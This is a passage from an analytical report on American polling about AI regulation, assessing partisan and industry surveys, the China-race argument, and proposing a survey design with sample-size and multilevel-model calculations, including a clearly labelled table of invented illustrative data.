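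- **Confusing AI with the cost of living.** ITIF argues that Blue Rose treats anger about prices and wages as anger about AI. This could be a serious flaw, but ITIF quotes no question that shows it. Its complaint that wages have risen modestly is a disagreement about the economy, and people can find life unaffordable while the median wage rises.
- **Choice of headline.** Blue Rose gave prominence to the 69% who thought superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful, and less to an almost even split between optimists (44%) and pessimists (41%) about AI's future. ITIF is right that the choice affects the impression readers get. But the two questions are about different things, and a person can be optimistic about AI and still fear a superintelligent version.
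- **A false statistic.** Blue Rose tested a political advertisement claiming that AI is projected to eliminate 75% of jobs within five years. ITIF says that no credible research supports this. Showing voters such a figure is hard to defend, but the test measured whether the advertisement persuaded people, and it doesn't make the answers to earlier questions wrong.

ITIF also points out that the last slide presents the rhetoric that most "increases support for Democrats". This partisan aim, which Blue Rose disclosed, is a good reason to read the questions carefully. But it doesn't show whether a particular question is biased, since a partisan pollster needs accurate results to advise its clients well. Blue Rose doesn't seem to have published a reply.

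ITIF's tests apply equally well to TechNet's surveys. TechNet asked how concerned people were about harm from a "fragmented system", which assumes the harm, and it contrasted one national policy with an option that sounds chaotic. Its main question also gave no drawbacks for either side, whereas Blue Rose's worker question at least gave one for each.

### Answering the China argument with polls

Supporters of preemption relied heavily on the argument that the US is competing with China. At a hearing in September 2025, the Republican congressman Darrell Issa argued that a patchwork of state laws would make the country lose its edge, according to the transcript in the House Judiciary Committee's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025). Neil Bradley of the US Chamber of Commerce wrote that a patchwork would give China and other competitors "a leg up". Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Czar Unsure on Targeting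 California* (2025) quotes the White House adviser David Sacks describing "50 different states running in 50 different directions", which is close to the option TechNet's respondents had rejected.

The argument that regulating AI would help China predates the fight over state laws. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces it to 2018, when Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting American innovation in areas such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz later claimed that SB 1047 would "let China take the lead on AI". Transformer, whose main funder also supports work on catastrophic risks, argues that China's government is more interested in spreading AI through its economy than in racing to build superhuman systems, but accepts that some people who warn about China are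 sincere.

Critics responded with polls. In March 2026 the Human Artistry Campaign, a coalition of creative organisations that wants copyright protection from AI companies, gave Semafor a survey it had commissioned. *AI guardrails more popular than beating China, survey finds* (Jones, 2026) names the sponsor and reports that AI guardrails and copyright protection had more support than the belief that it is important for America to lead China in technology. Jones's description fits separate ratings of each item better than the choice between them that the headline implies. If respondents did rate the items separately, many could have supported guardrails and also wanted to beat China.

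Demand Progress handled a similar comparison more carefully. Ted Cruz, the Republican senator who had championed the ten-year ban, introduced a bill in September 2025 that would let AI companies bypass some federal rules. In response, Demand Progress's *Instead of Listening to Americans* cited Gallup's 80% and kept the clause about slower development. But it replaced "maintain rules for AI safety and data security" with wanting the government to "prioritize the safety of AI", which is broader than support for existing rules. In Demand Progress's own poll of 1,700 voters, 79% wanted companies to prove their systems were safe before release, but only 57% wanted more government oversight "even if it means slower AI progress".

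Shortly before the 2026 midterm elections, The Next Web published an article under two titles. In one, Iowa and Ohio voters backed safety measures "over winning the AI race". The other, the headline *AI safety measures win over 70% of voters in Iowa and Ohio* (Stanciuc, 2026), leaves out the race. A reader who sees only the headline can't tell that voters were comparing safety with anything.

These polls can't refute Issa's or Bradley's claim that state laws would help China, because that is a prediction about companies and governments, and even a large majority of voters could be wrong about it. Polls can only test whether the public would put the race first. The evidence that it would not is fairly good, although the New Majority survey shows that support for limits can fall sharply once people have thought about China.

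### Did the polls change any decisions?

Campaigners have cited polls in policy debates. The Daily Signal's *Don't Let Big Tech Hold America's Kids Hostage*, an opinion article in a conservative outlet, used the Institute for Family Studies result to argue against preemption in the defense bill. Schneier on Security's *As the US Midterms Approach* (2026) cited two polls to argue that Trump's order went against what voters wanted. It gives one of them only as a net score of +48 for more AI regulation, which could mean 74% in favor and 26% opposed, or 55% in favor and 7% opposed with many people undecided.

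Examples from officials are rarer. Senator Bernie Sanders cited Gallup's 97% figure on social media to urge Congress to regulate AI, according to BeInCrypto's *97% of Americans Want AI Regulated*. The 97% agreed that AI safety should be subject to rules, but not necessarily rules from Congress. Vigers and Lall report that 54% wanted the government to make rules for AI companies, and 53% wanted companies to develop shared rules together. Sanders had also proposed a moratorium on new data centers, but the 97% figure doesn't measure support for that. Two Democratic senators rejected the moratorium because of China, and one of them, John Fetterman, called it "China First".

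Other speeches and letters cite little polling. On 3 June 2025, five days after Common Sense Media published its poll, Senator Edward Markey attacked the ban on the Senate floor. In the speech, printed in the Congressional Record as *AI Civil Rights Act* (2025), he cited a letter from 260 state lawmakers and another from 40 state attorneys general, but no poll. (The Record names the speaker as Merkley, but Markey's office published the same remarks as *Markey Blasts Republican Efforts to Ban State AI Regulation*.) When Markey and Warren (2025) asked fellow Democrats to oppose preemption in the defense bill, they pointed to the 99–1 vote and to the governors and attorneys general who had objected. Sanders told the Senate in February 2026 that the country should not be racing China, but the only poll he cited in that speech (Congressional Record, 2026) was about teenagers using AI for companionship.

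Issa's opening statement didn't mention a poll either, and none of the documents listed for the hearing record has a title that refers to one. These are only a few texts, and politicians may read polls in private without citing them. But the texts suggest that members of Congress found a letter from a Republican governor or 40 attorneys general more useful in public than a poll result.

The 99–1 vote is poor evidence that polls changed minds. Common Sense Media had found Republican voters opposed to the ban by 50% to 31%, a clear lead but far from the Senate's near-unanimity. Even Cruz voted to remove the ban. Senators also faced pressure from their own states' officials, and Markey had threatened to challenge the ban under a rule that keeps provisions unrelated to the budget out of such bills. Either the pressure or the threat could have produced the result without any polling.

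Polling seems to have made little difference to Trump's executive order. Even the industry's own poll, TechNet's November survey, found that only 17% of voters wanted the president to decide on AI laws, while 49% wanted Congress to. Trump signed the order a few weeks later.

The order's content offers a better hint of influence. *Targeting State AI Laws Undermines, Rather than Advances, U.S. Technology Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares the order with an earlier leaked draft. In the final version, the administration disclaimed any plan to override state laws on several subjects, including data centers and child safety. CSIS interprets this as recognition of how much political traction those issues had in the states. Child safety was also the theme of Common Sense Media's poll, in which 70% said Congress should not block state laws because that could roll back protections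 for children. The administration may have seen that figure, or it may have listened to governors, parents' groups or its own supporters. To show that the poll mattered, we would need a memo or an account from someone involved, and neither seems to be public.

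## How firm are these opinions once people weigh the arguments?

In the summer of 2025, 79% of Americans in a University of Maryland survey favoured compulsory testing of some AI programs after reading five arguments for it and five against. People's general preference for caution therefore seems fairly firm. But the survey left out the argument about China, hardly anyone calls AI the country's biggest problem, and people have different things in mind when they answer questions about AI.

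### How much do people care about AI?

In Gallup's *Most Important Problem* (2026), people answer the question "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" in their own words. So few mention AI that Gallup has no category for it. The nearest category, the advancement of computers and technology, got 1% or less in 2026.

Listing AI as an option makes little difference. Puck's *July 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), a survey of 1,004 likely voters for an American news company, listed AI among 16 issues. Only 2% chose it as the biggest issue facing the country and another 2% as the second biggest, compared with a combined 45% for the cost of living.

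People can be certain that AI companies should test their products and still consider AI a low priority. Some who fear that AI will take their job may also have picked "jobs and the economy" from Puck's list. AI was a much more common choice when Public First asked about concerns for the next five years, so many people may see it as a problem for later. Still, politicians have less reason to fear the large majorities in AI polls if only 4% of voters rank the issue first or second.

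Other answers in the same survey are better evidence that some people have no opinion. When Puck asked about President Trump's handling of AI, 22% were unsure whether they approved, compared with 3% for the economy, immigration or foreign policy. When asked whether AI would do humanity more good or harm, 23% were unsure, and the rest split almost evenly.

On the most general questions, the overall results have been steady for years. Pew Research Center (2025) has repeatedly asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited or more concerned:

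| Survey | More concerned | More excited | Equally both |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 18% | 45% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 15% | 46% |
| July–August 2023 | 52% | 10% | 36% |
| August 2024 | 51% | 11% | 38% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 10% | 38% |

Concern rose by 14 points in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, then barely changed. Totals could stay steady even if people were making up their answers, and only interviewing the same people repeatedly, as Converse did, would reveal this. But random answers can't explain the rise in 2023, which suggests that many people were responding to something real.

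### What do people picture when they read "AI"?

Changing the name of the technology made no detectable difference in a 2018 survey experiment by Zhang and Dafoe. Respondents rated how much they agreed that AI, robots, or both need careful management, with the wording assigned at random. On a scale from −2 to 2, average agreement was 1.49 for AI, according to the appendix of their report, published by GovAI. It was 0.03 lower for AI and robots together and 0.09 lower for robots alone, and both differences could easily be due to chance.

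The statement was very mild, though. More than 80% of Americans agreed with it, and people who think almost any powerful technology needs careful management will agree whichever one the question names. The result doesn't show that "AI" and "robots" would get the same answers in a question about speed, bans or China.

Another experiment in the same survey found that the terms bring different things to mind. Respondents saw one of four terms (AI, automation, machine learning or robotics) and picked the applications that use it from a list of ten. For nine of the ten applications, including Google Search, driverless cars and industrial robots, the number of people who picked the application depended on the term they saw. So people in the first experiment may have pictured different machines and still agreed that all of them need careful management.

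Answers that don't change with the wording can also suggest weak opinions. Zhang and Dafoe asked how AI would affect the number of jobs, randomly giving people a time frame of 10, 20 or 50 years, or none. The answers were about the same in every group, and roughly a quarter of people said they didn't know. People who had thought much about the subject would probably expect different effects after 50 years than after 10.

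The newsletter Second Raven argues in *What Do People Really Think About AI?* that what people mean by AI matters a great deal. In October 2025 it asked 500 American adults whether products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, and 50% agreed while 20% disagreed. A chatbot then interviewed them about what they had been thinking of. Most mentioned only AI's effects on individuals, such as saving time. The other 36% mentioned at least some effects on society, such as job losses or surveillance.

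| What people had in mind | More benefits | Not more benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Only effects on individuals | 62% | 10% |
| At least some effects on society | 31% | 39% |

Second Raven concludes that what people were thinking about "entirely" determined their answers. The data can't support this, because nobody assigned people to think about individuals or society. Someone who already dislikes AI is more likely to bring up job losses, especially when a chatbot asks them to explain an answer they just gave. Zaller and Feldman had the same problem with remarks people made after answering. Also, 31% of those who mentioned society still saw more benefits than drawbacks.

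The newsletter also uses this difference to explain why Pew found far more concern than excitement in 2025, while the polling firm Ipsos found Americans evenly divided over AI's benefits and drawbacks. But Pew's question mentions AI "in daily life", which should make people think of their own experience and answer more favourably. A simpler explanation is that the two questions measure different judgments, since a person can find AI useful on balance and still feel more concerned than excited about its spread.

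The interviews are still a reason for caution about questions on safety and speed. A respondent who pictures a chatbot that helps with emails may see little reason to slow AI down, while one who pictures mass unemployment may see a very good reason to. A poll would record them as disagreeing about policy, even if they would agree when picturing the same technology.

### Does safety still matter when other things vary?

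A question about safety and innovation alone may make the choice between them seem more important than people would otherwise find it. In the experiment reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, the political scientists Magnus Lundgren and Jonas Tallberg made it one of three features of a proposal. They surveyed 14,239 adults from online panels in seven countries in December 2025. Each person saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI and chose one from each pair. Three pairs concerned the workplace, three policing and three warfare. These features varied at random:

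- **Purpose:** to strengthen "people's safety against AI harms" or "technological innovation in AI".
- **Who develops the rules:** government authorities or technology firms.
- **Level:** national or international.

People chose a proposal 12.5 percentage points more often when its purpose was safety instead of innovation, while each of the other features made a difference of about 3 points. In the table, a positive number means people preferred the first option in the column heading. An asterisk marks differences too small to rule out chance by the usual standard.

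| Country | Safety over innovation | Government over firms | International over national |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 22.2 | 5.2 | 3.4 |
| Germany | 21.0 | 5.7 | 4.2 |
| United States | 16.8 | 2.8 | 0.4* |
| South Africa | 14.2 | −3.0* | 7.0 |
| Brazil | 9.3 | −2.6 | 4.6 |
| India | 3.0* | 1.6* | 5.4 |
| China | 1.3* | 10.5 | −4.0 |
| All seven | 12.5 | 2.9 | 2.9 |

Lundgren and Tallberg write that people in all seven countries prefer safety. The evidence for China and India is weak, because both results fall just short of statistical significance unless the researchers leave out the weights that make each sample resemble the population. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in those two countries may care more about technology-driven growth. Americans preferred safety much more strongly, although the United States is also a leading AI power, so leading in AI doesn't seem to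 be enough to make a public put innovation first.

None of these numbers is a percentage of people who support something. The 12.5 points is the gap between how often people chose safety proposals and how often they chose innovation proposals, averaged over all the pairs. In three-sevenths of the pairs, both proposals had the same purpose, so the purpose couldn't affect the choice. For the other four-sevenths, the share of choices that went to safety must have been about

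0.5 + 0.125 / (2 × 4/7) ≈ 0.61.

The same calculation gives about 65% for the United States. These figures are shares of choices, and very different mixes of opinion could produce them. Safety would win 61% of the choices if 61% of people always chose it and 39% never did. It would also win 61% if 22% always chose it and the other 78% ignored the purpose, since they would pick safety half the time by chance (22 + 39 = 61).

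Some people chose carelessly. About 39% failed a demanding attention check, and people picked whichever proposal came first 56% of the time. The order was random, so this preference for the first proposal didn't favour safety, but careless answers pull every result towards an even split. The preference for safety was slightly stronger among people who passed the check.

No proposal in the experiment had a stated cost, which made each one easier to support. Supporting innovation also doesn't necessarily mean wanting AI to advance as fast as possible. The closest the experiment came to raising rivalry between countries was the introduction to the warfare questions, which mentioned both battlefield advantages and the danger of arms races. Safety proposals led by 13.7 points on those questions, slightly more than in the workplace (12.1) or policing (11.8). This is mild evidence that thinking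 about military competition doesn't make people abandon safety, although the introduction named no rival country.

### How much can a single argument do?

A one-sentence argument for or against AI has had only a small effect on opinion. For *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (2021), Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues surveyed 1,936 American adults from a probability panel in March 2020. After reading a definition of AI, one randomly assigned group read that some people say it can make people safer, improve lives and solve many of the world's problems. Another read that some people say it brings many dangers and "could spell the end of humanity". A third group read both arguments, and a control group read neither.

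People then said how far they supported developing AI, funding AI research with public money and banning AI altogether. The researchers combined the answers into a scale from 0 to 4, with higher scores for more favourable views:

| Argument | Average support for AI |
|---|---|
| None | 2.50 |
| Benefits | 2.59 |
| Dangers | 2.41 |
| Both | 2.55 |

Only the difference between the "benefits" and "dangers" groups was statistically significant, and it was small, at 0.17 standard deviations. A randomly chosen person who had read about benefits would be more favourable than a randomly chosen person who had read about dangers about 55% of the time, compared with 50% if the arguments had no effect.

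Pictures made no clear difference by themselves, but they seem to have mattered when combined with the arguments. Average support was 2.70 among people who read about benefits and saw pictures representing the virtual assistants Alexa and Siri, and 2.22 among those who read about dangers and saw menacing AIs from films, including a Terminator robot.

The control group may not have been entirely neutral. Everyone read a definition that described AI as computers "being able to think for themselves", wording that Monmouth University had also used in its unusually negative poll. If that definition had already made people uneasy, the sentence about dangers would have had less additional effect. Bingaman and colleagues also suggest that longer or repeated messages, or messages about specific risks to the reader, might have more effect. The survey took place well before ChatGPT, so people may now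 have more experience to weigh against an argument.

### Ten arguments and a decision

The Program for Public Consultation, a research group at the University of Maryland, has respondents read a briefing on an issue and rate the strongest arguments on each side before they say what the government should do. Experts from both sides review the material for accuracy and balance, according to the group's *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

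The Program for Public Consultation's *Americans on Artificial Intelligence* gives the full questionnaire for its AI survey, which 1,202 adults from opt-in panels answered between 30 July and 7 August 2025. The first proposal would require tests for new AI programs that make important decisions about people, such as who gets a loan, a job or medical cover. The government or an approved outside body would run the tests, and companies could not release programs that failed. People read and rated ten arguments, alternating for and against the proposal, starting with one in favour.

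| Argument | Very convincing | Very or somewhat convincing |
|---|---|---|
| **For:** the government should prevent harm, as it does with new drugs | 39% | 83% |
| **For:** companies cut corners, so caution is worth some lost innovation | 40% | 84% |
| **For:** AI errors have already done serious harm, such as false accusations of fraud | 47% | 84% |
| **For:** companies have used AI against their own customers | 45% | 82% |
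| **For:** many AI programs treat some groups worse than others | 33% | 77% |
| **Against:** too much caution raises costs and hurts innovation | 20% | 60% |
| **Against:** industry can test its products faster than the government | 22% | 64% |
| **Against:** existing laws already deal with any harm | 20% | 62% |
| **Against:** companies that harm customers will lose them | 19% | 59% |
| **Against:** federal officials could build their own bias into the tests | 25% | 69% |

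A majority found each of the ten arguments at least somewhat convincing. The shares for the first argument on each side add up to 143%, so at least 43% of people found both convincing, as Zaller and Feldman's account predicts. But people found the supporters' arguments "very convincing" about twice as often as the opponents' (41% on average, compared with 21%).

In the end, 79% favoured the proposal and 20% opposed it. At least 39% of the sample (60 + 79 − 100) must have accepted the argument about innovation and still favoured the tests. That is stronger evidence of a considered preference than high support on a question that mentions no drawbacks. Steven Kull, who directs the program, said in a University of Maryland release that people distrust government regulation but are "clearly more wary of the unconstrained development and use of AI". The ratings are consistent with this, since the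 most successful argument against the tests was about biased federal officials.

The other proposals got similar results:

| Proposal | Favour | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| Let the government audit AI programs already in use | 78% | 23% |
| Make companies disclose how they trained their AI when the government asks | 74% | 26% |
| Require labels on deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, video or audio | 80% | 20% |
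| Ban deepfakes in campaign advertisements | 80% | 20% |
| Work towards a treaty banning weapons that fire without a human decision | 74% | 26% |

Nearly everyone gave an answer, apparently because the final questions had no "not sure" option. Some of the support was lukewarm. On a scale from 0 to 10, where 5 meant "just tolerable", 70% rated the tests above 5, so at least 9% of the sample favoured the tests but rated them 5 or lower.

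Support was weakest among people who knew least about the subject, which is the opposite of what we would expect if the large majority were mainly a product of ignorance. Half of independents had read or heard little or nothing about the concerns over AI, compared with about a third of Republicans and Democrats. Independents favoured the tests by 63% to 37%, while 84% of Republicans and 81% of Democrats were in favour. Support also rose with education, from 75% among people who had not gone beyond high school to 93% among those with a postgraduate degree.

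The survey can't show whether reading the arguments changed anyone's mind, because the Program for Public Consultation didn't ask for people's views before the briefing or include a group that skipped it. Support might have fallen from 90% or risen from 60%.

### The missing argument about China

A survey's designers choose which arguments respondents weigh, and none of those in the Maryland survey mentions China. This omission is strange because the survey aimed to present the strongest arguments in the debate, and by 2025 politicians and industry groups were regularly warning that regulation would help China. The only argument to mention "US-made AI products" came from supporters of the tests, who argued that caution would increase confidence in those products.

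The questions on autonomous weapons came closest to testing an argument about rivalry. Opponents of the treaty argued that countries or terrorist groups that refused to sign it, or broke it, would have an advantage over those that obeyed it. Although 60% of respondents found the argument convincing, 74% favoured the treaty, so at least 34% found the argument convincing and still favoured the treaty. The argument also included claims that AI weapons would be more accurate and keep soldiers safer, so we can't tell how many people found the part about rivals convincing.

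An argument about China might have reduced support for the tests. In the New Majority survey, support for limits on AI fell by 16 points after two questions about China, and a fall of that size would have left 63% in favour of the tests. The comparison is rough, because that survey asked about limits on AI development in general, whereas these tests apply to programs that decide things like loans and benefits. Testing a bank's loan software seems less likely than general limits to give China the lead in AI.

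For the same reason, the survey shows little about how people would weigh a race to build the most powerful systems. The briefing called losing control of such systems a "long-term or hypothetical" concern and said it would be covered later, but the only later proposal on dangers of that kind was the weapons treaty.

The results also come from people who have just spent about 20 minutes on the subject, which most voters never do. In an election, voters are more likely to see one argument in an advertisement, without a reply from the other side. A survey with a balanced briefing is therefore a better guide to what people would want on reflection than to how they would vote.

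### What happens when people discuss AI?

In a Deliberative Poll, participants answer a questionnaire, read balanced material, discuss it in small groups, question experts and answer the questionnaire again. Organisers often compare participants with a control group that doesn't take part, to rule out the effect of news during the same period.

The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes an event of this kind in October 2025, with 202 participants from across the United States and another 52 from Colorado. They discussed proposals from Colorado's Consumer AI Act, which covers algorithms that make or predict decisions about people, but not generative AI such as chatbots. The event therefore concerned safety in the same sense as the Maryland survey and had little to do with how fast companies should develop more powerful systems.

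In an earlier study, Sveinung Arnesen, James Fishkin and colleagues compared participants in a Deliberative Poll with a control group. Participants became more supportive of using AI in decision-making after learning about specific uses, according to *Science and Technology*, a page from CDDRL, Stanford's centre for research on democracy.

This is compatible with the Maryland results, because a person can want a public agency to use AI and also want somebody to test it first. But it shows why the choice of material matters. People who study useful applications may come away more relaxed about AI than people who study false fraud accusations and rejected insurance claims, even if everything they read is accurate. In small-group discussions, a confident participant or a moderator can also affect what the others think.

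## What would a sound survey of race versus safety look like?

One survey could show how much mentioning China changes what people say about AI safety. A polling organisation would put the same basic question to about 3,800 randomly recruited adults, randomly assigning each person one of eight versions. It would then repeat the China test with about 30 different wordings to see whether the result holds for other questions.

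### One question, eight versions

The question offers a choice between compulsory safety tests and tests that companies design for themselves. Three features vary independently, each with two forms, which gives eight versions.

| Feature | Half of respondents see | The other half see |
|---|---|---|
| China | An introduction about American companies | The same introduction with "and China" added |
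| Cost clauses | None | One on each option |
| Order | Compulsory tests first | Companies' own tests first |

The plainest version, with compulsory tests first, reads:

> Companies in the United States are competing to develop more powerful AI systems. Which is closer to your view?
>
> - The federal government should make American companies pass independent safety tests before they release their most powerful AI systems.
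> - The federal government should let American companies decide for themselves how to test their most powerful AI systems.
> - Not sure

The version with China, cost clauses and the opposite order reads:

> Companies in the United States and China are competing to develop more powerful AI systems. Which is closer to your view?
>
> - The federal government should let American companies decide for themselves how to test their most powerful AI systems, even if they miss some dangerous faults.
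> - The federal government should make American companies pass independent safety tests before they release their most powerful AI systems, even if useful new systems come out about a year later.
> - Not sure

The versions with and without China differ by only two words. Both mention competition, so a difference in the answers would come from naming China rather than from the idea of a race. Neither includes a prediction that China will overtake the United States, because that would add an argument as well as a name. The effect will therefore probably be smaller than in polls that include a warning about losing the lead, and a pollster who wants to measure the effect of that warning should test it separately.

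The cost clauses are the same whether or not the introduction names China. If the year's delay turns more people against testing when China is named, they are probably inferring that China would gain from the delay. The two costs should also be about equally unwelcome. Before the main survey, the pollster could ask a few hundred other people how bad each cost would be, and rewrite the clauses if one seems much worse.

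The survey then asks two follow-up questions. The first is how strongly people hold their view, which helps separate settled opinions from guesses. The second is Pew's question about whether the United States or China is more advanced in AI, including its "not sure" option. This question has to come after the main one because it names China. But people who have just read about China may answer it differently, which would make it harder to compare those who think America is ahead with those who don't. A pollster with a standing panel can avoid this by asking who is ahead in a separate survey some weeks earlier.

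### Who should answer?

The respondents should come from a probability panel. Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) for its June survey on the AI race describes how one works. Pew posts invitations to a random sample of home addresses and asks the adult with the next birthday to take part. Even so, few of the people it first contacts end up answering any given survey:

0.12 × 0.74 × 0.40 × 0.86 ≈ 0.03, or 3%.

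These are the shares of people who answered the recruitment survey, agreed to join the panel, were still active in June and completed the questionnaire. Weighting by age, education, party and past vote corrects some of the bias from losing people at each stage, but it can't correct for traits that nobody measures.

A worse problem with opt-in panels is that some members don't read the questions. Mercer (2026), in *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls*, analysed a November 2024 survey of 11,114 volunteers. On a forced choice about undocumented immigrants, 43% picked the stricter option when it came first and 34% when it came second. Across 13 questions, putting an option first raised its share by an average of 7 percentage points. About 18% of the volunteers also claimed at least one of four practically impossible things, such as having visited the International Space Station.

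Even when the order is random, inattentive people shrink the measured effect of the wording. If 18% of a sample ignore the question, a 5-point effect among everyone else shows up as 4.1 points (0.82 × 5). Removing the people who failed Mercer's trap questions roughly halved the advantage of coming first. Matching volunteers to voter records made it worse, mainly because many honest people refused to give their names and addresses.

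Opt-in panels might also exaggerate the effect of wording. Langer Research (2026) quotes a finding by Pape and Price that question wording matters less in probability panels. People who skim may miss most of a question but notice a striking word.

Fraudsters can also use chatbots to answer surveys. Pew Research Center estimates that a fraudster with five AI accounts could earn $30,000 a month from opt-in surveys, compared with $22 from Pew's own panel. How common this is seems to depend on the company supplying the responses. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study that found signs of machine-written text in fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but around 16% of 400 responses from another company. Prolific, a firm that sells survey research, paid for the study and built the detection tool.

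### How many people?

The number of people needed for each half of a comparison is

n = 2(1.96 + 0.84)² *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

where *p* is the expected share choosing an answer and *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting. The 1.96 comes from the usual 95% test, and the 0.84 gives the survey an 80% chance of detecting a difference of size *d* if it exists. For *p* = 0.5 and *d* = 5 points:

n = 2 × 7.84 × 0.25 / 0.0025 ≈ 1,570.

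The whole survey needs about 3,140 people, with 1,570 on each side of a comparison. The China wording, the cost clauses and the order each split the same people into halves, which makes eight versions with about 390 people seeing each. The group for each version can be this small because everyone's answers count in all three comparisons.

Detecting larger effects takes far fewer people. *How you word a poll question can have a large impact* (Morris, 2026) reports that 76% of Americans supported a "path to citizenship" for undocumented immigrants but only 45% supported "amnesty". Even a 20-point gap can be detected with about 100 people in each half of the sample. But five points is a sensible target for a two-word change, and a much smaller effect would rarely alter what a poll means for policy.

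Finding out whether China affects one party more than the other is much harder. This is an interaction, meaning a difference between two differences. Gelman (2023), in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction*, sets out the arithmetic for a sample of N people who divide evenly between two wordings and two groups. If σ is the standard deviation of individual answers, the standard errors are:

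- **Effect of the wording on everyone:** √(σ²/(N/2) + σ²/(N/2)) = 2σ/√N
- **Difference in the effect between the groups:** √(4 × σ²/(N/4)) = 4σ/√N

The standard error for the interaction is twice as large because each average comes from a quarter of the sample instead of half. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so halving one takes four times as many people. Detecting an interaction of 5 points therefore takes about 12,500 people. Gelman thinks interactions are more often about half the size of the main effect, which would require a sample 16 times as large as the main effect needs.

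A survey of 3,140 people would have only about a 29% chance of detecting a 5-point party difference and a 10% chance of detecting a 2.5-point one. Statistically significant estimates from small samples also tend to exaggerate the true effect. In Gelman's example with a 10% chance of detection, they are on average more than three times too large.

Weighting raises all these numbers. When a pollster counts some people more than others to match the population, the results depend more heavily on fewer people and the margin of error grows. The increase in the sample needed is called the design effect, and readers can estimate it from published figures. For 3,488 people, the margin without weighting would be 0.98 / √3,488 ≈ 1.66 points. Pew reports 1.8, so the design effect is

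(1.8 / 1.66)² ≈ 1.2.

Pew Research Center's *Methodology* (2026) for another survey reports a margin of error of 1.4 points for 9,750 people, which implies a design effect of about 2. The AI Policy Institute's June survey had a margin of error of 4.2 points for 1,007 people, which implies a design effect of about 1.85.

| Effect to detect | Before weighting | Design effect of 1.2 | Design effect of 2 |
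|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points from naming China | 3,140 | 3,760 | 6,270 |
| 5-point difference between parties in that effect | 12,540 | 15,050 | 25,090 |
| 2.5-point difference between parties | 50,180 | 60,210 | 100,350 |

The survey needs weights to estimate how many Americans favour testing. Weights matter less for comparing the wordings, because random assignment makes that comparison fair for the people in the sample even without them. The pollster should report the comparison with and without weights. If the two results differ much, the wording probably affects some kinds of people more than others.

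People's own inconsistency is another obstacle. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, report that about a quarter of respondents answer differently when a survey repeats a question. Suppose that everyone has a real preference but picks the wrong one of two options with probability *e*. Two answers then disagree with probability 2*e*(1 − *e*). Setting this to 0.25 gives *e* ≈ 0.15, and a 5-point change in real preferences would move the poll by only

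5 × (1 − 2 × 0.15) = 3.5 points.

On this model, surveys understate how far China changes people's minds. *Is Survey Instability Due to Respondents Who Don't Understand Politics* supports the model's main assumption, concluding that people have stable preferences but make errors in reporting them. Converse, by contrast, thought many had no opinion at all. The pollster could measure these errors directly by giving a few hundred people the same version again two weeks later.

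### Thirty wordings instead of one

Testing eight versions of a question shows how wording affects answers to that question only. Naming China might matter more in a question about pausing AI than in one about testing it. Clifford and Rainey point out in *Estimators for Topic-Sampling Designs* that researchers usually fix such details and so run just one of many possible experiments. Researchers could instead draw many questions at random from a defined pool, run the same experiment on each and combine the results. In *Topic Sampling*, Rainey, Clifford and Leeper (2023) recommend 25 to 50 topics and 20% to 50% more respondents than a single experiment would need.

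Dreksler and colleagues describe a database of about 1,800 survey questions on AI from 218 studies, which could supply part of the question pool. The database stops at 2023, so the pollster would have to add newer questions from sponsors on both sides of the debate. After removing duplicates and questions that don't set caution against speed, the pollster would draw about 30 at random and write two versions of each, one that mentions China and one that doesn't.

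A multilevel model then separates the typical result from the variation between wordings. For a person who sees wording *j*:

answer = *a*ⱼ + *b*ⱼ × China + individual variation

The answer is coded as 1 for caution and 0 for anything else, and "China" is 1 if the question names China and 0 if not. *a*ⱼ is support for caution under wording *j* when the question doesn't name China, and *b*ⱼ is the change in support when it does. In the model, the *a*ⱼ vary around one average and the *b*ⱼ around another, and the model estimates both averages and both spreads.

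The following data are invented to show the method. A real study would need more than six wordings. Each percentage is based on 400 hypothetical respondents.

| Wording | Caution, no China | Caution, China named | Raw change | Model's estimate of the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 78% | 72% | −6 | −6.5 |
| B | 70% | 60% | −10 | −8.6 |
| C | 64% | 61% | −3 | −4.9 |
| D | 74% | 66% | −8 | −7.5 |
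| E | 58% | 44% | −14 | −10.7 |
| F | 76% | 75% | −1 | −3.9 |
| Average | 70% | 63% | −7 | −7 |

The raw changes vary partly by luck. Their variance is 22.4, and with groups of 400, chance alone would produce about 10.7. The rest reflects real differences between wordings:

√(22.4 − 10.7) ≈ 3.4 points.

Since about half the variance (11.7 / 22.4) is real, the model moves each wording about halfway toward the average, so wording E goes from −14 to −10.7. The same subtraction for support without China gives a spread of about 7.4 points.

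The pollster could then report that support for caution averages 70% when the question doesn't mention China, and that most wordings would give between 55% and 85%. Naming China lowers support by 7 points on average, though the effect ranges from almost nothing to about 14 points. The 70% is the closest thing here to an opinion independent of wording, and the 7.4 points measure how much support varies with wording. But the average depends on the pool of questions, and a pool with more questions hostile to caution would give a lower average.

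Adding wordings can improve an estimate of the average change more than adding people. In the invented data, the estimate from 4,800 people has a standard error of 1.9 points. Spreading the same people over 30 wordings would reduce it to about 1.5 points.

### Before and after the survey

People who disagree about AI policy should help write the questions. Colson and Ball managed to agree on wording for SB 1047, and a pollster could also include an industry group and someone whose main concern is competition with China. Where they can't agree, each could add a preferred question to the pool. The results would show how much their disagreement over wording affects the answers.

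The pollster should register the analysis publicly before the first interview. Three features allow seven tests (three of single features, three of pairs and one of all three together). Even if wording had no effect, at least one of these tests would look significant about 30% of the time. Testing by party, age and sex would raise that further. Data Colada, a blog on research methods, suggests that researchers often find interactions by trying subgroups until one gives a significant result. The registration should name the effect of China as the main test and list any party comparison in advance. It should also set the rules for removing careless respondents and state that "not sure" counts as an answer when deciding whether there is a majority.

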